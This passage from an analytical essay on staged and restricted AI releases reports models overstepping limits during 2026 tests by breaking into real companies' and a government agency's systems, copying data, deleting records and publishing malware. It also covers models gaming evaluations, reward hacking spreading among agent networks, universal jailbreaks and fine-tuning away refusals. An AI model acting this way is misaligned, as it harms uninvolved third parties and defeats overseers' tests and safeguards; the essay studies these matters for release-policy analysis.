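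OpenAI looked for real misuse by monitoring public forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It found some talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, and a few explicit plans, but no sign that anyone had written the code. The people involved seemed to know little about machine learning, and their interest had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that this method would not reveal sophisticated criminals or governments, and that several governments had experimented with the model.

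### The case against the delay

Researchers disagreed about the delay from the start. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reports that some considered it a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt. Journalists described the danger more strongly than OpenAI had, as in The Next Web's headline *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). OpenAI had called its decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

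The lack of observed misuse fits the critics' view that the danger was overstated, but it is weak evidence. By the rule of three, nine months without a serious case would rule out only rates above about four a year, even if OpenAI's monitoring caught every case. If it caught one in ten, the limit would be about 40 a year. For most of that time, only versions smaller than the 774-million-parameter one were public. That version had been public for at most three months when OpenAI released the full model, so there was no evidence from public use of the full model itself.

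A stronger criticism is that OpenAI could not control the timing. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. A student at the Technical University of Munich rebuilt the model but decided not to publish it after talking to other researchers. Students at Brown University published a similar model before OpenAI's final release, partly to show that they could.

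In February, OpenAI had already written that some researchers could reproduce its results, and that withholding the model would at least limit how many could do so at first. Some other developers also held back their larger models, including the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, which had built a news-writing model called Grover. The delay therefore probably kept GPT-2 from people who could download a model but not train one. Nobody knew for how long, because groups kept unpublished work private and OpenAI mostly failed to find out how far the replications had progressed.

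Critics also argued that withholding a model hinders the research needed to defend against it. Grover's developers held that the best detector of machine-written news is the model that wrote it, so releasing large models helps defenders. OpenAI's results partly contradicted this. Its best detector, based on RoBERTa, a model that does not generate text, outperformed detectors based on GPT-2 models of similar capacity. Withholding GPT-2 still limited research, because four partners, each with a separately negotiated agreement, could study only a few questions, and researchers without the money to train their own model had to wait.

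*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board choose who gets early access. This would bring in a wider range of users, and auditors would have less reason to fear losing access if they reported something unflattering.

### Why a released model cannot be recalled

A robotaxi pilot limits the number of cars, whereas OpenAI limited GPT-2's ability by releasing smaller versions first, and each version could spread to any number of users. OpenAI could delay the next version but could not withdraw one it had already released. If spammers had adopted the 355-million-parameter version in June, OpenAI could have held back the 774-million-parameter version, but it could not have stopped them from using the copies they had. It therefore had to judge whether each version was safe enough from the evidence available before its release.

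That evidence came partly from smaller models, on the assumption that risk rises with size. In Kreps and McCain's scores, the rise was uneven. Roughly doubling the parameters from 355 million to 774 million added 0.65 points, but doubling them again added only 0.19, so anyone projecting from the first step would have overestimated the full model. Other abilities could increase faster than expected, and they depend on more than size. Grover wrote believable news more reliably than GPT-2 because of its training data. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that nobody yet knew how to compare different language models' potential for misuse.

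The record of how GPT-2's smaller versions had performed in use was only weak evidence that the larger ones were safe. Such a record is good evidence only about a version that is probably no more dangerous, and OpenAI released the smaller versions first because it thought the larger ones were more dangerous. OpenAI's partners avoided this problem because they could study the full model itself, and OpenAI could end their access.

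Before publishing a model's weights, developers can also offer it as a service hosted on their own computers. This lets them observe the same model they will release while they can still withdraw it. Stability AI tried this with its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, but *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked after 12 days. Substantial research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or even years.

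Some developers plan to host a model for only a short time before releasing its weights. According to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled its Kimi K3 model on 17 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. It released them on schedule, and Willison (2026) found seven providers already offering the model. If a serious danger had emerged the next week, Moonshot could have shut down its own service but not the services run by others.

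In October 2026, Meta published the weights of an older model, Muse Spark 1.2, under the name Muse Spark Open. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta is keeping its more advanced Muse Wonder closed for security and performance reasons. Opening an older model allows time to learn from its use first, but people using a hosted service cannot normally modify the model as freely as those who download it.

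### Testing the worst case before release

Developers cannot correct an open model after release, so some now try to find out beforehand what people could turn it into. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, which it released in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that a rigorous assessment has to cover the ways a malicious person could feasibly modify the model, not just whether the original refuses dangerous requests.

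Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing but could not build such a model from scratch. Further training reduced the model's refusals of unsafe requests almost to zero without making it less capable. They then trained it for each field and compared it with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk level. In biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

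In biology, the modified model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the others. On tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average. In cybersecurity, it scored below o3 on every test and failed every exercise on a simulated network unless it received hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level even after this training. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open model already scored about as well as the unmodified gpt-oss.

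This is much better evidence about a release than a smaller model's record, because it concerns the model people will download. But it is only an estimate of the worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training data were limited and their tools simple, so a determined outsider might do better. Outsiders also have more time and can use methods invented after the tests.

Comparing a release with existing open models can miss a gradual rise in risk, just as comparing each ChatGPT update with the last could. If every developer accepts a model that scores three points higher than its best open rival on a test of dangerous ability, ten releases raise the best score by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warned of this and recommended judging absolute risk as well.

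Testing can also come too late to affect the decision. Callahan (2026), in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback.’*, reports that British and American government testers published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before the weights came out. Moonshot had already announced the release date, and Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3* (2026) displayed a countdown to it. The testers found that the model's safeguards failed to stop it from helping with offensive cyber operations. The Decoder (2026) reports that a British test found its cyber abilities far behind those of the leading models. This second finding was more reassuring, since people who download a model can remove its safeguards anyway.

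### What a delay buys in late 2026

A developer that withholds a model gains time only until someone else publishes one as capable. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open models take to match the scores of closed models that the public can use. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November 2026, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind in December. Several leading open models since 2024 had been two to six months behind. These figures exclude any stronger models that companies have not released.

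The gap can be larger for a particular danger. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts it at six to seven months for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company judged in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. If the gap stays the same, an open model could have similar abilities by about March or April 2027, so a company can gain roughly six to seven months by limiting such a model to chosen customers.

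For a developer of open models, the lead over the next developer willing to publish matters more. By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese and American open models are about three months apart. If Moonshot copied GPT-2's nine-month schedule, an American company could publish an equally capable model about six months before Moonshot finished releasing its own.

A longer delay would need cooperation among developers. In 2019, Solaiman and colleagues recommended that laboratories tell each other more about unpublished work, since the effect of one release often depends on other releases. Governments could also impose a delay, but Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the US government debated a ban on open weights and decided against it. An American ban alone would not have stopped Moonshot from publishing in China.

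## Restricted releases of frontier models in 2026: Claude Mythos and GPT-5.6

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released some of their strongest models in stages by limiting who could use them. Both companies ran the models as services, so they could still withdraw access after release, which developers of open models cannot do. Anthropic had to withdraw access in June.

A restricted release can give software defenders a head start over attackers, and its success then depends on how many flaws they fix in time. It can also produce evidence about the model, and it succeeds at this if the first users find problems that earlier tests missed. The 2026 releases made some progress toward giving defenders a head start, but little of what the public has learned about the models' dangers came from their first users.

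### From April to July

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Public condition for widening access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations | Much stronger safeguards, with no measure of how strong |
| 12 June | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Nobody outside Anthropic | None |
| 26 June | Claude Mythos 5 | Roughly 100 companies and federal agencies | None |
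| 26 June | GPT-5.6 | About 20 companies | No "concerns" during extra testing, a term left undefined |
| 1 July | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Access began to return | |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | The public | |

Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave it to organisations that maintain important software so that they could fix their code before attackers had a similar model. In its 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that nobody yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models, and that it would release them generally once it had developed far stronger safeguards. The update reported how many flaws partners had found, but did not describe any monitoring of how they used the model or any event that would make Anthropic end a partner's access.

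Davison (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* that Anthropic began adding partners in early June. Infosecurity Magazine, which also published Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), put the number of new organisations at 150.

A US executive order the same month called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls, the rules on supplying sensitive technology to foreigners, to Anthropic's two newest models. According to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the directive required Anthropic to suspend access by foreign nationals. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that the company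 disabled all access late that evening. A service that does not check its users' nationality cannot quickly exclude only foreign nationals, and Greenberg Traurig advised other AI companies to consider whether they need such checks.

Two weeks later the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a limited group again, as *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports. On the same day, 26 June, OpenAI opened a preview of GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol (the strongest), Terra and Luna. Accounts of how participants were selected differ slightly. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved the participation of about 20 companies, and Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that customers needed government clearance first. OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" their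 participation with the government, in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026).

Customers in the preview could use the models through Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, or build them into their own software, but could not use them through ChatGPT. Automated monitors checked answers as the models wrote them and could pause an answer for review, while other systems looked for suspicious patterns across an account's conversations. OpenAI wanted to learn whether these safeguards would restrain misuse and whether they would hinder legitimate work. Axios reported that the government supported a wider launch within weeks unless the extra testing raised concerns. In its announcement, OpenAI did not specify how long the preview would last or what results would end it.

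The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, withdrew the controls on Anthropic's models after officials evaluated the "diversion risks now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion means a technology reaches people or uses the exporter was not supposed to supply. The word "now" implies that something had changed since 12 June, but Lutnick did not say in his statement what it was. Anthropic announced on 30 June that it would begin restoring access the next day (quoted in Willison, 2026).

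GPT-5.6 reached the public on 9 July, after 13 days of preview. Android Authority's *OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 models are here* (2026) noted that the release might take 24 hours to reach everyone. On 6 August OpenAI extended the family, giving free-plan users a new default model, according to its *GPT-5.6* (2026). By then ordinary chat used newer versions of the models than Codex did, so experience with one was only partial evidence about the other.

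### Whether defenders used their head start

Outsiders can measure only part of Project Glasswing. Partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can find and patch flaws in their own products without listing them publicly (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*). But Anthropic also searches open-source software for flaws and publishes running totals. The figures below come from Anthropic's May update, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

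| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models had found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The share of patched flaws doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a patch nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Maintainers released just over three patches a day between the two dates. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws. The actual workload is smaller because some reports are mistaken and maintainers will decide not to fix some of the rest. Users also remain exposed to a patched flaw until they install the patch.

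VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) took a harsher view on 9 November. The company, which sells data on software vulnerabilities, counted only 217 findings marked as fixed, 15 more than in September. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 candidates over the same two months. VulnCheck also counted 1,654 duplicates and 419 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn.

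The count of 15 new fixes is misleading. VulnCheck counted the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, which lists each finding the company has reported or plans to report. Cornelißen points out that Anthropic's total of 629 covers every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to the report. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) recorded 421 on that measure in September, so the increase was 208. The denominator matters just as much. Dividing 217 by all the candidates gives a success rate of 0.6%, while dividing 629 by the number of reported flaws gives 12%. The second rate is fairer to maintainers, who cannot fix flaws they haven't been told about, but it doesn't show how far Anthropic's reporting lags behind its searching.

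VulnCheck's complaint about the burden on maintainers is much stronger. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without an independent check, some at the maintainers' request. It advertises that 94.2% of findings are valid, but that figure covers only the 6,376 that outside security firms reviewed, about a sixth of the total. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity and left nine undecided. By May, several maintainers had told Anthropic they were overloaded, and some had asked it to slow down.

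Cornelißen adds that since 26 October curl has required reports of low- and medium-severity flaws to be made in public, because so many were arriving from all sources. Attackers can therefore read about those flaws as early as the maintainers can. A large volume of reports can thus remove the secrecy that defenders need for a head start.

Companies that own their code have fared better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with a weaker Claude model. But Anthropic's May update reports that business customers had used Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes much of this speed to these businesses repairing their own software, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Restricted access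 to the strongest model may therefore matter less to defenders than having enough people to check and repair the code.

The length of the head start depends on when others got a comparable model. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to turn software flaws into attacks. Sol went on general release 93 days after Glasswing began. Judging by the dashboard's published totals, maintainers had patched between 97 and 421 of the open-source flaws by then. Software companies customarily allow 90 days between reporting a flaw and publishing it, so the period for a flaw reported on 22 May would have run until 20 August, six weeks after Sol's release. Sol's safeguards are meant to block the most dangerous uses, so they probably preserved some of the defenders' lead, but a comparable model with open weights would end that protection.

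VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 officially catalogued vulnerabilities it traced to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. It could equally mean that defenders used their head start to patch the important flaws first, or that attackers had easier targets. To tell whether the head start was successful or unnecessary, researchers would have to know which flaws attackers would have found by themselves.

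Anthropic has at least made part of its record checkable. For each ledger entry, it publishes a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the finding's details. The code doesn't reveal those details while the flaw is secret, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can confirm that they match the code.

### What the first users revealed

Practical use showed that the Claude models exaggerate the severity of flaws. Of the flaws for which Garrity could also find a maintainer's rating, the models put 91.5% in the two most serious categories, while the maintainers put only 51.3% there. This exaggeration wastes the time of the people repairing the flaws, and a laboratory test of whether a model can find a known flaw would not have exposed it.

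Glasswing, however, provided almost no evidence about whether Anthropic could stop an attacker from misusing Mythos, the question on which Anthropic had said a general release depended. Partners had legitimate work to do and no reason to spend weeks trying to defeat the model's safeguards. Their experience does show how much damage a similarly skilled attacker might do with Mythos, since attackers and defenders use much the same technique to find flaws.

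The public evidence on GPT-5.6's safeguards also came mainly from people who were not preview customers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published with the general release, describes work by four private organisations that specialise in red-teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses. They had access from 3 June, more than three weeks before the preview, and looked mainly for universal jailbreaks, ways of phrasing requests that defeat a model's safeguards across many tasks. The best universal jailbreak from OpenAI's own automated search at first let the model solve 10% of a set of hacking exercises, but the figure fell to zero after further changes. The chapter on safeguards credits no discovery to the preview's customers and does not give the rate at which the safeguards wrongly blocked them.

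The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) got more worrying results. It found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours, and they appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one, then released the model even though AISI expected more testing to uncover similar jailbreaks.

OpenAI's argument for doing so was that severe harm takes a long chain of steps, and an attacker who needs a new jailbreak at each step will work slowly and risk losing the account. In the company's tests, the model also could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target without human help. That result is reassuring about the worst cases, but the argument about jailbreaks is weaker than it looks. An attacker with a universal jailbreak does not need a new one at each step, and some of AISI's jailbreaks worked through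 long tasks such as finding flaws and developing ways to exploit them. AISI's testers did have help that real attackers lack, since they could read the safety monitor's reasoning and see immediately how it had classified each answer.

Another 13 days with 20 approved companies would have added little to this evidence. Suppose that one account in 10,000 belongs to a serious attacker. Ten million accounts would include about 1,000 attackers, while a random group of 20 would have a 0.2% chance of including even one, and vetting would lower that chance further. A period without misuse among vetted companies therefore can't be used to estimate how often misuse would occur in a wider release, because vetting removes the behaviour that the safeguards are supposed to stop. Attackers also try new methods when old ones fail, and can share whatever works, so a low rate of successful misuse in the first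 month may not hold in the second.

Approved companies are a better sample for judging false alarms, since many later customers will also use the model to review code or search for flaws in their own systems. But *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* notes that OpenAI did not disclose the 20 companies' names or types, so outsiders cannot judge how representative they were. Because the preview excluded ChatGPT, it also could not have revealed faults in ordinary conversation, such as the flattery that forced OpenAI to withdraw an update in 2025.

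OpenAI studied ordinary conversations with a different method, called deployment simulation. It took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, from users who allow the company to use their data, and had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new last reply for each. Software then counted the replies that broke OpenAI's rules. From these counts, OpenAI predicted that forbidden sexual content would rise from about 0.05% of replies to 0.07%, and that unacceptable answers on mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. To check the method, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 and compared the results with that model's real conversations. The simulated rates were typically off by a factor of 1.2.

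The method is a form of shadow mode, and it can measure small differences without exposing users to the new model's replies. A live trial would need about 235,000 replies from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise in sexual content. The simulation also has shadow mode's main weakness. GPT-5.6 wrote one reply to a conversation that GPT-5.5 had shaped, and no user read or answered it, so a harm that builds up over many exchanges would not appear.

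Both companies have since made some of their restrictions permanent. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its programme for verified security professionals and created three tiers of access. OpenAI reserves its most sensitive cybersecurity functions for customers who prove their identity and purpose. Such tiers can preserve part of verified users' head start indefinitely. They become stages of deployment only if the companies use what they learn from one tier to decide what to allow in the next.

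### Who controls the gate

TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* relays a report that the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology had raised concerns. Officials reportedly believed that a staggered release would let American intelligence agencies identify threats before criminals or hostile governments could use the model. This is a third use of a limited stage, which gives time to intelligence agencies rather than to the developer or its customers. It is plausible because agencies that study foreign hackers may recognise dangerous uses that a company would miss. But OpenAI had already been previewing GPT-5.6 to the government for a month, and officials did not need to choose its customers in order to test it.

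OpenAI accepted a phased release, conceding that access should widen gradually because no benchmark can capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. But it objected to a government access process becoming the long-term default, arguing that this would keep the best tools from developers, businesses, foreign partners and people who defend software. It went along with the request because it saw this as the fastest route to a general release. OpenAI has an obvious commercial interest in this position, but its point about defenders is sound. Volunteers in many countries maintain the open-source software that American companies use, and a rule against foreign users excludes many of the people who would have to write the patches.

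Anthropic, whose customers had all lost access, also supported letting the government block unsafe releases, provided that a statute granted the power and the process was transparent, fair and based on technical facts (statement quoted in EIN Presswire, *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

*The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 29 June 2026) argued that the treatment of GPT-5.6 showed the government was adopting a policy for the whole industry rather than singling out Anthropic. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), published by Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reached a similar conclusion. The June order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement, but after the government forced one company to withdraw its models, the next company had good reason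 to treat a request as an instruction. The Lawfare analysis describes the result as licensing in practice.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, reports that officials finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. The liberal think tank considers the framework voluntary in name only. The secrecy is a serious defect whether or not licensing is a good idea. An outside authority can usefully hold back a company that is eager to release, and the AISI's results suggest there was something to discuss before 9 July. But without published criteria, the public cannot tell whether 13 uneventful days meant that the model had passed a test, and developers cannot prepare for the next gate. California's regulators named the faults that Waymo had to correct when they barred it from freeways, but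 the public statements about Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 contain nothing comparable.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can give a more independent account of a model than its developer can, but only of what the developer lets them see. The GPT-5.6 system card summarizes work by METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI models can complete on their own. METR detected the model exploiting faults in the tests or breaking their rules so often that it did not consider its result a robust measurement. It judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, relying partly on other evaluations and on incident reports from OpenAI. That conclusion therefore depended partly on which incidents OpenAI had noticed and shared.

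Anthropic and OpenAI tried to reduce this dependence. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

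Embedded evaluators could address the problem that arose at Cruise, whose staff knew about the dragging well before its regulators did. An evaluator with an employee's access might learn of such an incident on the first day. Evaluators could also examine how customers use a restricted model, which neither company has described in much detail. The comparison with bank examiners is limited because examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change its conduct, whereas METR is a nonprofit that Anthropic invited in.

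OpenAI's right to ask for a delay could matter more than its right to redact. OpenAI expanded access to GPT-5.6 from about 20 companies to the public in 13 days, so a report delayed by even two weeks would have come out after the decision it was meant to inform.

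## Harms that a limited trial cannot reveal or contain

An AI model can cause harm outside the company developing it even during testing before release, which should be the safest stage because it takes place in a closed environment. In 2026, models that Anthropic and OpenAI were testing reached the open internet and broke into the systems of several companies and an Australian government agency. None of these organisations had agreed to take part in a trial, and the developers discovered some of the intrusions only months later.

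### Tests that reached the outside world

Most of the known incidents happened during cybersecurity exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Developers run these exercises without the safeguards of their public products to measure everything the model can do. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that omitting the safeguards is safe only if the exercise is contained.

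Anthropic began checking its own exercises on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Among 141,006 test runs, Anthropic found six in which Claude models had entered real systems. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic reported in September that it had found a fourth incident in August, in transcripts that its first search had missed. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests.

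| Model under test | What it did | When | When the developer found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems | January | August |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Between April and July | 24 July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious program that ran on 15 real systems, then used a security company's credentials | Between April and July | 24 July |
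| Anthropic's internal research model | Broke into a company's application, then stopped when it recognised that the target was real | Between April and July | 24 July |
| OpenAI internal agent | Entered an Australian Medicare statistics portal and read non-public files | 19 June | By 12 August |
| OpenAI internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Broke into Hugging Face and took credentials and some private data | Mainly 11–13 July | 20 July |

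The open connection does not fully explain the model's unauthorised actions. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in a separate test, and the model again took a series of unauthorised actions.

The direct harm seems to have been limited. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had opened patients' records, and the *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), treats the Medicare breach as important mainly for exposing how unprepared the government was. The review also called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. According to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI told the agency responsible for Medicare 83 days after the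 intrusion, by emailing an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and staff there took almost 36 hours to notice the email. OpenAI's chief strategy officer later apologised to members of the Australian parliament (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*).

In July, Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as people intend. It was partly reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself. But when its researchers re-ran that model from various points in the transcript, it kept attacking most of the time, so the stop may have been luck. By September, Anthropic had concluded instead that its models tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet, and were willing to do harm in the narrow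 pursuit of a task. Its audits before release had found no sign of misbehaviour this serious.

Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The Medicare case involved another company's model, but it is still a reason for caution because that agent had only been asked to research medical spending.

More cases emerged in the autumn. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki site earlier in the year, which the company confirmed only after Reuters published the story. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) described further incidents in October. OpenAI rated two of them "critical", but had taken months to discover or disclose them.

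### Rare harms, and harms that spread

Suppose a chatbot does something gravely harmful once in a million sessions. A trial of 10,000 sessions has a 1% chance of showing it. If the trial is clean, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 10,000. With 100 million sessions a day after release, that bound allows 30,000 harmful events a day, while the true rate would produce 100. A larger trial helps, but only slowly:

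| Sessions in the trial | Chance that the trial shows the harm | Daily events that a clean trial still allows after release |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 95% | 100 |

Even these figures assume that the harm could occur in every session. After its first review, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. They involved seven runs, a rate of about one in 69 million. The first review covered only cybersecurity runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, and its rate was about one in 23,500. The second rate is a much better measure of exposure, because a model with no route to the internet cannot break into anyone's computer. A company could therefore run a very large pilot without internet access and learn nothing about this danger.

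A trial is likely to miss some harms, but this matters less when its small scale also limits the damage. If each robotaxi failure injures one person, an operator that limits the number of trips also limits the number of injuries, regardless of what it learns from the trial.

This protection disappears when a single event can spread. For example, a fault might, once in a million sessions, release a program that copies itself onto a million computers. A trial of 10,000 sessions would have a 1% chance of setting it off. Keeping the trial small makes the disaster less likely than in a full release, but no less severe. A 1% risk may look modest to each developer, but if 100 developers each run such a trial, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them causes the disaster.

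Claude Mythos 5's malicious program caused a mild version of this problem. A single test run affected 15 systems unrelated to the test. The program was available for about an hour before the software library's own security system removed it. At the same rate, it would have affected 360 systems in a full day. The extent of the damage therefore depended on how quickly an outside party removed the program, and hardly at all on how many tests Anthropic was running.

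A limited trial also cannot contain irreversible harms. Withdrawing a faulty model does not make stolen data secret again, and a developer cannot recall open weights once it has released them.

### Shared triggers and slow harms

A trial gives far less evidence about failures that hit every machine at once than its size suggests. If a company runs a new program on 10,000 machines for 30 days without trouble, it has 300,000 machine-days of evidence. For faults that strike machines independently, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 1 in 100,000 machine-days. But if the danger is a trigger that reaches every machine at once, such as a particular date or, as in the CrowdStrike outage, a particular file, the trial has observed only 30 days, and the trigger could still occur as often as one day in ten. A longer trial would lower that limit, but adding machines would not.

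Counting failures requires the same caution here as it did with Waymo's cars in construction zones, because several failures may share one cause. Four of the six runs in Anthropic's first review involved attacks on the same company because the exercise happened to use its name, so they are closer to one failure than to four.

A small trial limits the damage from a shared trigger that arrives during the trial, but not from one that arrives after every machine has the new version. An operator can retain some of this protection by keeping a different version on part of its fleet, as long as the two versions do not share the fault.

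Harm can also appear after the stage has ended. OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal on 19 June, and the company had documented the intrusion by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. A gate review held 30 days after the intrusion would have found no record of it.

This problem gets worse as a release grows. Suppose a product's total number of users to date doubles every month, and a certain harm takes three months to show. When the total reaches 80,000, only 10,000 of them started at least three months ago. A clean record therefore supports an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the harm's rate, eight times the bound calculated from all 80,000. By the time the earliest users begin to report the harm, eight times as many people have been exposed to its cause. The operator can avoid the error by counting only people who have used the product for long enough, but has to guess how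 long that is.

### Effects that appear only at scale

Some harms appear only when many people use a system. A navigation app can send 100 drivers down a quiet street without trouble, but sending 100,000 would block it, and a pilot with 100 users could not reveal this.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) looked for such effects among AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction. Reward hacking means getting a passing mark by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Vaid gave agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code would fail. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test, which its instructions forbade.

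When the agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running the same OpenAI model. Each agent could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that never did. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

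In a separate experiment, cheating spread even though an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the shared record, 59 went on to cheat themselves. Warnings worked better than rejecting the cheats. When the honest agents in the networks told others about the faulty test, cheating reached 12% after three rounds instead of 30%.

The number of agents did not by itself cause the cheating. In teams of 256 that had no earlier work to look at, only 2 of 159 agents cheated. Even at that rate, a group of 256 independent agents would have about a 96% chance of including at least one cheater for the others to copy. Two cases are a weak basis for this estimate, and the chance could plausibly be as low as one in three. A developer that tested a single agent would probably see no cheating.

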